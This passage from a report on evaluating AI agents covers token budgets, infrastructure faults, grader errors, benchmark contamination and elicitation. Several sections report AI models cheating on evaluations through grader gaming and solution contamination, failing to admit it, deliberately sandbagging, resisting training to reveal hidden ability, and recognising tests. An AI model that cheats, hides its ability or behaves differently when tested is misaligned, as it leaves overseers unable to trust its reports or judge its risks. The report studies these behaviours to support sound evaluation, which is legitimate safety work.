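| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23–30 million |

In the two benchmarks with large gains, the model answers without tools, so starting over wastes little work. In the other three, the model has to explore the files or the problem again in each new run. The gains were smaller for newer models, and on FrontierMath three of them did better with one long run.

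Part of the HealthBench gain is probably grading error. On a scale from 0 to 1, the grading model's scores were more than 0.2 too high about 17% of the time and too low about as often. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out, which is true of an average but not of the best of ten runs, because picking the best favours runs that the grader overrated.

For tasks with a continuous score, such as making a program as fast as possible, there is an exact standard for judging a long run. If someone makes $n + m$ independent attempts, each is equally likely to be the best, so the best of $n$ beats the best of the other $m$ with probability $n/(n+m)$. On the Elo scale used in chess, a player rated $d$ points higher wins with probability $1/(1 + 10^{-d/400})$. Setting the two equal gives

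$$d = 400 \log_{10}\frac{n}{m}$$

Ten times as many attempts are therefore worth exactly 400 points, whatever the task. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) used this to assess four coding agents on 14 open-ended problems, with up to 100 million tokens per run. At small budgets, several agents gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in budget, so continuing a run was better than starting a new one. At the largest budgets, all four gained less than 400.

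An evaluator can stop each run when the gain drops to 400 and use the rest of the budget for new runs. On a shape-packing puzzle with a total budget of 100 million tokens, this meant three runs. Together they scored 264 points higher than one long run, which corresponds to winning about 82% of the time, and 355 points higher than ten short runs, which corresponds to about 89%.

A flat curve for single runs therefore doesn't prove that the agent has reached its limit. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr points out that one attempt typically levels off, but many independent attempts may keep finding solutions.

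### Choosing a budget

The following procedure finds out whether a budget is large enough.

1. Choose the largest budget that matters for the decision. For a buyer it is the budget in live use, and for a safety institute it is what the stated class of attackers could afford.
2. Run a sample of tasks several times at that budget. For each run, record how many tokens the agent had used when it first solved the task, how many it used in total and why it stopped.
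3. Plot the capability curve, which is the share of runs that had succeeded by each budget $b$, with tokens on a logarithmic axis.
4. Measure how steeply the curve is rising at the end. McFadyen and colleagues calculate

$$g = \frac{C(b_{\max}) - C(b_{\max}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

where $C(b)$ is the success rate at budget $b$ in per cent, and treat less than 1 point per tenfold increase as a plateau.

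5. If the curve is still rising, raise the budget, or report the score as a lower bound: "at least 40% with up to 50 million tokens".

One set of long runs gives the score at every budget up to the limit, but only if agents don't plan around the limit. Epoch AI's harness shows the model how many tokens remain, so the first 10 million tokens of a 50-million-token run may be quite different from a run with a 10-million-token limit. METR (2026) recommends telling agents their budget and how the test will score them. Evaluators who do this need separate runs at each budget. The final result also needs checking, since an agent may solve a task and then spoil its solution. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) found that later changes to a program can improve one model's results and worsen another's.

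The test for a plateau is very sensitive to luck. With 500 runs, two successes in the second half of the budget are enough to make a curve count as rising. A sensible evaluator would also check how many runs ran out of tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, 92% of the runs without feedback ended because the model kept submitting the same answer, so a larger budget would have made little difference. On TerminalBench, 34% ran out of tokens.

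AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for each test by checking whether extra tokens still let a model solve harder tasks. Evaluators can fund larger budgets by cutting unnecessary repeats. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes software that stops repeating tasks once the estimate is precise enough or no longer changing. On public benchmarks, the software saved 57–97% of the planned runs, though the saving depends on how many runs the evaluator had planned. It requires more data when success rates are below 1%, where a single success may matter most.

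### Is a very large budget realistic?

Critics object that a score at an enormous budget measures something no user would pay for. METR quotes Kapoor and colleagues, who point out that accuracy can keep rising almost indefinitely as spending increases. For example, the accuracy of AlphaCode, an early programming system, rose from nearly 0% with one attempt to over 15% with 1,000 and over 30% with a million.

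The budgets in AISI's tests are much smaller. In March, runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about \$10 on average and never more than \$60. McFadyen and colleagues list about \$80 for a run of The Last Ones. If one run in ten succeeded, each success would cost \$800, while 20 hours of an expert's time at \$100 an hour would cost \$2,000. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that the ratio of the agent's cost to the human's is what matters. If an agent uses ten times as many tokens on a task that takes a person ten times as long, the ratio stays the same. If it keeps using more tokens on the same task, it will eventually cost more than a person.

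Any fixed level of performance also quickly becomes much cheaper, according to research that METR cites, although the best available performance remains expensive. A criminal gang may be able to afford next year what only a government can afford this year. This is a good reason for a safety institute to test at large budgets, but it doesn't apply to a buyer who has to pay today's prices.

Both can use the same results if the evaluator reports cost alongside success. Irregular proposes cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. In this invented example, an agent attempts 100 different tasks once each, at \$1 per million tokens, and stops when it succeeds:

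| Token limit | Tasks solved | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2 | \$99 | \$50 |
| 5 million | 20 | \$455 | \$23 |
| 10 million | 30 | \$830 | \$28 |
| 50 million | 40 | \$3,430 | \$86 |

AISI and Irregular found the same dip in real data, and AISI suggests using the lowest point to choose a budget. That suits a buyer with plenty of similar tasks, who would choose 5 million tokens here. A safety institute that stopped there would report 20% and miss half of what the agent can do. Raising the budget from 10 to 50 million tokens solves ten more tasks for \$2,600, or \$260 each, which is cheap for an attacker who expects to gain \$10,000 from each break-in. The attacker could first try several fresh runs of 5 million tokens and pay for longer runs only on targets where the short ones keep failing.

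## Runs that break and runs that pass wrongly

An agent can run out of memory on the test computer or get an incomplete response from an overloaded server, and the harness may record either as an ordinary failure. A run can also pass wrongly if the grader accepts a wrong solution or the agent finds the answer online. Repeating the runs does not correct these errors.

### When the test computer is too small

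Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. When Anthropic ran the test on its own computers, up to 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure faults, and the scores didn't match the official leaderboard. Anthropic's setup treated the recommended amount as both a guaranteed minimum and a hard limit, and shut down any task that exceeded it even for a moment, while the leaderboard's setup allowed tasks to exceed it briefly.

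For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same harness at six settings, from strict limits to none. Three of them show the pattern:

| Limit | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within the noise |
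| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Extra memory, up to about three times the recommended amount, made the test more reliable. Brief spikes in memory use stopped killing runs, but the score hardly changed, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, extra memory made the test easier. Errors fell by only another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4, so most of the gain can't have come from avoiding crashes. Agents could now use methods that need a lot of memory. In one statistics task, some models start by installing a big collection of standard packages, which uses up the memory under a tight limit. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need very little, so the limit affects which model does better.

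The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify a guaranteed amount and a higher limit, close enough that scores at the two differ by no more than noise. It also advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the setups match.

### Faults at the company hosting the model

Testers often run an open model on another company's servers. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosts, and every model's score depended on the host. Some hosts refused requests because of rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer can send in a given time. Some returned empty answers or cut answers off before the advertised maximum length. In one case the reasoning-effort setting got lost between an intermediary and the host, so gpt-oss performed the same at low, medium and high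 effort.

A refused request produces an error that the harness can detect, but a truncated answer or a lost setting can look like a normal run. These faults affected newer models more than established ones, which biases comparisons against the models testers most want to evaluate. Testers can check a new host by running a benchmark with a known score through it before using it for anything else.

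Epoch AI counted errors as failures in this experiment because it wanted to measure the hosts. For its published scores, it normally reruns the affected questions until no errors remain.

### Failure, drop or retry

The rule for scoring broken runs can move a score by several points. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks once each. Half are easy, with a success probability of 90%, and half are hard, with 30%, so the average is 60%. If 10 runs break on easy tasks and 50 on hard ones, 441 of the 490 remaining easy runs pass and 135 of the 450 remaining hard runs pass, for a total of 576. The score is 57.6% if broken runs count as failures and 61.3% if they are excluded.

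| Rule for broken runs | Calculation | Score | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 576 / 1,000 | 57.6% | How often the system succeeds on this infrastructure, faults included |
| Drop | 576 / 940 | 61.3% | Success among finished runs, which include too few hard tasks |
| Retry until the run finishes | (576 + 9 + 15) / 1,000 | 60.0% | Success on working infrastructure, if faults strike runs of the same task at random |

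Dropping broken runs biases the score upward whenever those runs would have succeeded less often than the others. Here they would have succeeded 40% of the time, against 61.3% for the finished runs. With several runs per task, the evaluator can avoid this bias by averaging each task's surviving runs first and then averaging the tasks, so that hard tasks keep their full weight. This doesn't work if a task loses all its runs. OpenAI, for instance, ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure problems. If a model scored 70% on those 477, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 67% to 71%.

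Retrying can also inflate the score, because it gives the agent an extra attempt. In Anthropic's experiment, agents often hit the memory limit while pursuing an approach that wouldn't have worked. If all 60 broken runs in the example were like that, the agent would have failed them on any computer, and the right figure would be 57.6%. An evaluator should retry a run after a fault unrelated to the agent's behaviour, such as a server outage. If the agent's actions caused the crash and the memory limit is part of the intended test, the run counts as a failure. If the cause is unclear, the evaluator can report a range from 57.6% (if every broken run would have failed) to 63.6% (if every one would have passed).

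### When the grader is wrong

A false pass is a wrong solution that the grader accepts, and a false fail is a correct one that it rejects. SWE-bench Verified has many of both. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote extra tests that ran previously untested code and caught plausible but wrong solutions. These tests rejected about a fifth of the passing patches (proposed code changes) from the top 30 agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, dropping it to fifth place.

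Stricter tests can introduce new errors. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that Yu and colleagues had to revise or remove new tests on 53 of the 500 tasks before their main evaluation, because those tests required behaviour specific to the original fix.

The benchmark's original tests have the same weakness, because they come from the code change that first fixed each issue. In one task, the agent has to stop a date field from crashing when someone enters a huge number. The test passes only if the program returns exactly "0-0-0", a value that appears nowhere in the issue. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had two AI models look for such unstated requirements and flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public ones in SWE-bench Pro. They then had a model loosen the flagged tests in Verified and regraded 2,186 failed patches.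 Of these, 61% passed, enough to raise agents' scores by up to 12 points.

The true gain may be smaller, because the procedure probably lets some wrong patches through. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that had seemed sound, 29% of the patches that had failed on those tasks then passed.

A patch can also pass sound tests without being good enough to use. In March 2026, METR had four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 patches by AI agents, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had already adopted, so METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 68%. The adjusted rates still averaged about 24 percentage points below the automatic scores, and the maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the passing patches.

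Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the bug or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written, and passing those is a grader error only if the evaluation is meant to measure whether a project would accept the code. Unlike human programmers, the agents also had no chance to respond to the reviewers' comments. The newest of the five models was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be different for current models.

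### Answers the model has already seen

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. In an audit of 138 tasks that o3 didn't consistently solve, at least 59.4% had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. The benchmark's tasks or answers had also been in the models' training data, a problem called contamination. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks.

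Contamination and over-strict tests make each other worse. One task tests for a setting called edit_only, which the description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of Django had introduced this setting. A model that hadn't been trained on the later version could write an equally good fix and fail. OpenAI found evidence that models do better on problems from their training data, because training gave them details that the descriptions leave out.

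OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the advice after a similar audit. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's public tasks were broken. Some tests were too strict, while others checked so little that incomplete solutions passed.

### Agents that cheat

An agent can also find the answer during the run. Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator implemented it. They call it solution contamination when the agent finds, for example on the internet, information that gives away the answer, and grader gaming when it satisfies the scoring system without doing the intended work.

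An AI tool searched CAISI's past evaluations for cheating, and people confirmed the successful cases. Models solved the task by cheating in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and in about the same share on SWE-bench Verified. On CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, where agents have to exploit known software flaws, they did so in 4.8% of runs. Several models found unintended solutions to the same few tasks. CAISI says unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common.

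The UK's AISI found that every model it examined tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives an attempt rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has affected its published results.

If cheating is concentrated on the hardest tasks, it can make a result almost meaningless. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had previously tested in the same harness. The model's 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated those runs:

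| Rule for cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

Dropping the runs left no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative, the same problem as with broken runs. METR usually counts cheating runs as failures. That removes the undeserved credit, but it can underestimate the model, which might have solved some of the tasks if cheating had been impossible. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. A better remedy is to close the loophole and run the affected tasks again.

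Models differ greatly in how often they cheat. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates across 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of cases. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

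These rates come from Gray Swan's scenarios, so they don't show what share of passes on other benchmarks is false. But they show why a loophole's effect may not cancel out when evaluators compare models on the same tasks. Suppose 10% of a benchmark's tasks have a loophole and neither of two models can solve those tasks honestly. If one model cheats successfully on 0.8% of those tasks and the other on 62.8%, their scores rise by 0.08 and 6.3 percentage points.

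### Correcting a score for grader errors

If an evaluator knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake, there is a simple correction. Let $\theta$ be the true success rate, $a$ the share of correct solutions that the grader rejects and $f$ the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. The observed success rate $q$ is then

$$q = (1-a)\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta) \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{q-f}{1-a-f}$$

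The second formula is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI graders. In May 2026 Datacurve, a company with a rival benchmark, estimated both error rates for SWE-bench Pro. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the tests rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. For an observed score of 60%, the correction gives

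$$\theta = \frac{0.60-0.085}{1-0.24-0.085} = \frac{0.515}{0.675} = 76\%$$

With these error rates, a true success rate of 26% would produce an observed score of 26%. The observed score is too high when the true rate is below 26%, because false passes outnumber false fails, and too low when the true rate is above 26%, because the reverse is true. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the same pattern for any imperfect grader.

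The corrected figure is less certain than the original, because dividing by 0.675 makes the random error in the observed score about one and a half times as large. The error rates are also uncertain, because Datacurve used only 30 tasks from the benchmark and an AI model judged which solutions were really correct. If the true false-fail rate were 20%, the corrected score would be 72%, and if it were 28%, the corrected score would be 81%.

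Error rates may also differ between models. At a false-fail rate of 24%, even a perfect model would score only 76%, but OpenAI reports that the best score on the public tasks had reached 80.3%. The formula would correct that score to an impossible 106%. Datacurve's estimates may be wrong, or the tests may wrongly fail leading models less often because those models remember or correctly guess the required details. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that reusing error rates across models assumes that the grader behaves the same way with all of them. This assumption is false if one model cheats more than the others.

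Having experts regrade a random sample of the runs being scored is safer than relying on error rates from other models. Suppose the grader passes 60% of all runs. In a sample of 100, it passes 58 and the experts pass 70. The grader was 12 points too low on the sample, so the corrected score is 72%. The sample has to be large enough to give a precise adjustment.

### Checking the test

Reading transcripts, the full records of what an agent did, can reveal broken runs and cheating, but a small sample is likely to miss rare cheating. The booking company's engineers plan to read 30 passing runs. If 5% of the passes involved cheating, the engineers would have a 79% chance of reading at least one such run, but if 1% did, the chance would be 26%.

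AI reviewers can read every transcript. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with reviewers that flag too many runs, combining the verdicts of several models, and having people check the flagged runs. The reviewers became more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solution, because they could then spot runs that passed some other way. Evaluators can test their reviewers on METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), which contains transcripts labelled by people.

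Evaluators can't rely on asking an agent whether it cheated. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. AISI's staff therefore read transcripts before publishing a capability result.

Running a trivial agent, such as a script that submits an empty file, shows how much credit the grader gives for no work. On ComtradeBench, the trade-records test described earlier, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found that an empty file with tidy accompanying paperwork scored 0.648 out of 1. Invented records scored 0.987, the same as correct ones. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a system that directs coding agents to look for flaws in a benchmark's scoring. Evaluators can use it to search for less obvious loopholes.

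A known correct solution should pass. *Veritas* (2026) ran the reference solutions for 66 Terminal-Bench tasks locally. Of these, 22 failed, 10 gave no verdict and one task wouldn't start. An agent's failures on those 33 tasks would not have measured its ability. *Veritas* also made small changes to the working solutions, such as reversing a comparison, to see whether the tests would detect them. The tests accepted 44 of 133 altered versions. Most of these still met the task's requirements, but 10 broke a requirement that the tests didn't check.

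A reference solution can't reveal a mistake that it shares with the tests. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a SWE-bench Pro task in which the original programmers had made a check for "is not one of" work exactly like "is one of". The benchmark copied their faulty tests, so the faulty code passes and a correct solution fails. Comparing several independent solutions can expose this kind of error. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) advises investigating the benchmark if the solutions agree with one another but not with the answer key. It reports 28 faults that its researchers found in their own graders, all but one of which they had first blamed on the model.

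## Getting the model's best performance

Even with a reliable test computer and a sound grader, a score describes only one way of using a model. A safety institute usually wants $A_{\text{best}}$, the most that a stated group of people could get out of the model. An ordinary run tends to fall short of that for reasons that have little to do with ability. The model may refuse the task, stop to ask a question that nobody answers, or misuse a tool because the prompt explained it badly. A standard test counts each of these as a failure, even though an attacker could spend days getting past them.

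Evaluators first try to get the model's best performance through elicitation. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques, including prompts that encourage planning, access to a command line, a harness that makes the model revise its work, and several copies of the model that criticise one another. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as training with 5 to 20 times more compute would have.

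### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between the best performance that a class of users $C$ could obtain and the performance that the evaluator measured:

$$\text{gap}_C = A_{\text{best}}(C) - A_{\text{measured}}$$

The size of the gap depends on the users' skill and access. The invented model B from earlier scored 40% in a minimal harness, 55% in the buyer's harness and 79% in an expert-tuned one. If an institute measured 40%, the gap is 15 points for attackers who can build something like the buyer's harness and 39 points for those who can match the expert. Customers of an online service can usually change only the prompts and the harness, but someone who downloads or steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can also train it further.

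Refusals are a common source of the gap, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests and attackers look for ways around that training. Developers therefore run some tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which hasn't been trained to refuse. In July 2026, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign. The finished model refused, so the test didn't show whether it could have done the work. The helpful-only version fell well short of the ability needed to run such a campaign on its own. In September, Anthropic ran a similar test on a helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1.

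Results in academic papers can also fall short of what people can do with current models. *Frontier Lag*, a 2026 audit of published AI evaluations, attributes this gap partly to slow publication, limited access to models and poor reporting. A low score in a journal may therefore be weak evidence about current models.

### Sorting the failures

METR published a procedure for elicitation in 2024, when agents were much weaker than they are now. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet used them in a full evaluation. The central idea is to read the failed runs and treat each failure according to how easily someone could fix it.

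A spurious failure has little to do with ability, and a small change would fix it on nearly any task. A real failure has no obvious fix. A trade-off is easy to fix on one kind of task, but the fix may make the model worse at others.

| Failure | Examples | On development tasks | On the final tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The harness cuts off the instructions; the model refuses; the agent submits unchecked work with plenty of tokens left | Fix it | Fix it and rerun, or count the run as a success |
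| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult concept or can't use information from earlier in the run | Try to improve it with training or better tools | Leave it as a failure |
| Trade-off | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Look for a fix that doesn't harm other tasks | Leave it as a failure, unless the evaluator has chosen to treat it as spurious |

METR suggests two signs that a model's bad habit is spurious: an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could notice and correct it, and it keeps recurring in the same direction. Always giving up too early fits this description, but sometimes overestimating and sometimes underestimating how many tokens a plan will take is a real weakness in judgment.

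With current models, the whole procedure looks like this:

1. Divide the tasks into separate sets. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends setting aside two to five tasks for informal experiments, in addition to the tuning and final sets described earlier.
2. Give the model the best tools and harness available, and run it on the development tasks.
3. Read the failed runs and sort the failures. Fix the spurious ones, then improve the prompts, tools and harness to reduce the others.
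4. Repeat until no major type of failure remains. METR also allows evaluators to stop after dealing with the five most important causes, if new ones keep appearing.
5. If the model still refuses or seems to be holding back, train it on examples of good work, provided that the stated users could do the same or the evaluator suspects hidden ability.
6. Choose the final setup using only the development tasks, and score it once on the final tasks.
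7. Read the failures on the final tasks, correct the spurious ones and report every setup tried, including those discarded.

How the evaluator handles refusals can affect the score. Suppose that of 100 final runs, 50 pass, 40 fail for real reasons and 10 end in refusals. If the evaluator eliminates the refusals and those ten runs then pass as often as the other 90, the score is about 56%. Counting all ten as successes gives 60%. The higher figure is probably too high, but it's easier to obtain, and a safety institute may prefer to err on the high side. METR warns that if excluding or repeating runs lowers a score significantly, someone may be manipulating the evaluation to make the model look weak.

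### Why the final score needs fresh tasks

Searching for a good setup introduces a bias in the opposite direction. Suppose a team builds five harnesses that are all equally good, with a true success rate of 50%. It tests each one, and each measured score has a standard error of 2 points and an independent random error. The team then reports the highest score. On average, the highest of five draws from a bell curve lies 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the reported score will average

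$$50 + 1.16 \times 2 = 52.3\%$$

The search has improved nothing, but the score is 2.3 points too high, an error statisticians call the winner's curse. With two harnesses the score would be 1.1 points too high on average, and with sixteen it would be 3.5 points too high.

The harnesses usually attempt the same tasks, so part of their error is shared and cancels, as in a paired comparison. If their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the inflation shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so a correlation of 0.75 would halve it to about 1.2 points. Real differences between the harnesses also reduce the inflation, because the winner then ranks first partly on quality.

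A team can avoid this bias by picking the winner on development tasks and scoring it on tasks that played no part in the choice. Luck on the first set doesn't carry over to the second, so the new score is right on average, though it still has a standard error. The bias returns if the team tries several finalists on the final tasks and publishes the best result. Keeping the tasks secret doesn't prevent it either. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that the top model on a private benchmark's leaderboard can owe its place to luck just as easily as on a public one.

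The inflation can be large when the search uses few tasks. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model proposed four new versions, and the software kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256, it was 1 to 5 points higher. Measuring improvement on a separate set of 64 questions removed the average bias, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points. A team that reserves only a few tasks for the final score may therefore remove the bias but get a very noisy estimate.

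### How much improvement carries over

Several research groups now use AI agents to improve harnesses automatically, and the gains on new tasks vary widely. *AutoSaddler* (2026) reports that a harness found using a different collection of tasks raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on GAIA2, a benchmark for AI assistants, by 5.9 points to 57.4%. On Terminal-Bench 2, its best harness scored 2.5 points higher than one tuned by human experts.

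In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), tuning a harness raised scores less on tasks that were less like the ones used for tuning. Researchers tuned the harness on three tasks that involved making computer systems run faster, and the average score on those tasks rose by 0.12. The average rose by 0.06 on other tasks of the same type, or by 0.03 with a different model, and there was no clear gain on unrelated types of task.

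Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, found no gain from trying to improve the harness. They split the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for improving the harness, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 for the final score. The original and revised harnesses both averaged 63.2% across three models. With only 34 tasks and two runs of each, the test could have missed an improvement of a few points, but a large one is unlikely.

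The same paper shows how repeated attempts can look like a better harness. When the search could use the final tasks and their tests, one of the harnesses it tried solved 79% of the tasks at least once in five rounds, compared with 68% for the original harness in a single run. But the original harness solved 82% when it was run five times.

Adapting the harness to each task helped on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3% when it could revise its approach but not its harness. When it could also write new tools and notes for itself during the game, it scored 77.5% with the same limit on moves. These are the best scores reached during play, so they don't predict how one fixed harness would do on an unfamiliar game. But an attacker with a single target and plenty of feedback from it could work the same way. A safety institute worried about such an attacker should let the agent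 adapt during the final test and count every attempt against the agent's budget.

### Does elicitation give an upper bound?

Even after a thorough search, the final score is only a lower bound on the model's best possible performance. To say that a model can't do something dangerous, a developer needs an argument that it couldn't do much better than that score. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* divides the problem into which capabilities people could elicit from a model and which might emerge during deployment.

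To set an upper limit on what people could get a model to do, the developer hires a red team, a group that plays the attackers. This works if the red team is at least as capable as the people it represents. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably outnumber and outmatch the lone terrorists likely to misuse a model. No team can represent everyone who might work on a model with public weights, though, because researchers around the world will keep finding better methods. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the test as methods improve.

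A good red team doesn't settle what deployment might unlock. A model could do badly in the test and better in real use, without any skilled attacker, because something in its everyday inputs changes its behaviour. The developer can try to remove any such underperformance by training the model on some dangerous tasks and testing it on others. For the result to be an upper bound, three premises have to hold:

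- If the model would underperform on the test tasks, it also underperforms on the training tasks.
- Training penalises the underperformance.
- Penalising it removes it, including on the test tasks.

The first premise is doubtful when there are few tasks. Suppose a developer randomly splits ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing, and the model underperforms on only one of the ten. Half the time, that task will be in the test set, and the model won't be trained on it.

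The second fails if nobody can recognise or demonstrate the model's best work. A human grader who gives mediocre and excellent solutions the same mark doesn't penalise the mediocre ones. Training a model to copy people can make it perform worse if its own methods suit it better. On RE-Bench's machine-learning research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did.

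The third depends on how much training the developer can run and how rare the underperformance is. If underperformance affects only 1% of the training tasks, removing it hardly changes the average result, so training may leave it in place. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a good score, so it can't help if the model never produces a good attempt. Some abilities may also depend on what a model learns over a very long run, and a short course of training can't bring these out.

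A developer could instead argue that the model isn't holding back. Evidence for this includes scores that follow the trend of earlier models and a success rate that falls steadily as tasks get harder. Redwood Research thought the models of the time were barely capable of strategic underperformance, but models have improved a lot since then, so developers can't assume that judgment applies to new ones.

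### Experiments on hidden ability

A model that deliberately performs below its ability in a test is sandbagging. Researchers study sandbagging by training models to underperform unless the prompt contains a password. They can measure the hidden ability by including the password, then check whether a given technique recovers it without the password.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) turned this into a contest. A red team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging on at least one test. A blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging, without the passwords. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal signals, the blue team classified one of the five correctly. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

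Training was much better at recovering ability than at identifying the sandbaggers. Training on a single correct demonstration from the test restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. But training also raised the score of a model that wasn't sandbagging by 10 points on graduate-level science questions, so an increase didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. The size of the increase didn't show how much ability a model had hidden, either. On a set of hacking challenges, one sandbagger improved by about 35 points after training, but by only 13 when given the password.

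Selection bias may explain part of these increases, because the blue team trained on each demonstration for many rounds and kept the round with the highest score on the test itself. Training can also teach a model the answer. In the tic-tac-toe test, the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the moves in the demonstration.

The contest also produced a case where the first premise failed. One model was sandbagging on many tests, and training it on one of them usually improved its results on the others. A second model was sandbagging only on the hacking challenges, and training it on other tests didn't improve its results there. An institute that wants to estimate a model's best performance should therefore train it on examples from the same test, then score it on fresh tasks. It can do this without deciding whether the model was sandbagging.

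The type of training matters too. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning failed to recover the ability of some models built to resist it, while training on correct examples recovered it within 10 to about 100 steps. In practice, correct examples of a dangerous task are difficult to obtain.

Methods that need no examples have been less dependable. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* reports that small random changes to the weights improved sandbagging models and made others worse. When Taylor and colleagues tried a version of this, the best score under noise averaged 1.09 times the original on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 times on other tasks. That difference was too small and inconsistent to rely on. In *The Elicitation Game*, prompting recovered hidden ability on multiple-choice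 questions, but it was unreliable in the contest.

Researchers made all these models underperform, and a model that learned to underperform on its own might respond differently to the same techniques. In *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning*, for example, some models underperformed because of an instruction in their prompt. Training restored their performance by weakening their ability to follow such instructions, which might not help with a model that underperforms without being instructed to.

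### When a model recognises the test

A model would have to tell tests from real use to sandbag only in tests, and some models can. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models. The model's internal signals also largely separated tests from real use. Anthropic had so far seen only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

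Recognising a test biases a model's capability score only if it changes the model's performance. If a model recognises 80% of test tasks and this lowers its success rate on those tasks by 10 percentage points, its score will be 8 points too low. Evaluators therefore need to estimate both how often a model recognises tests and how much this changes its performance. The International Network asks them to report any case where a model says it recognises a test, but warns that a model may recognise one without saying so.

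### Setting a safety margin

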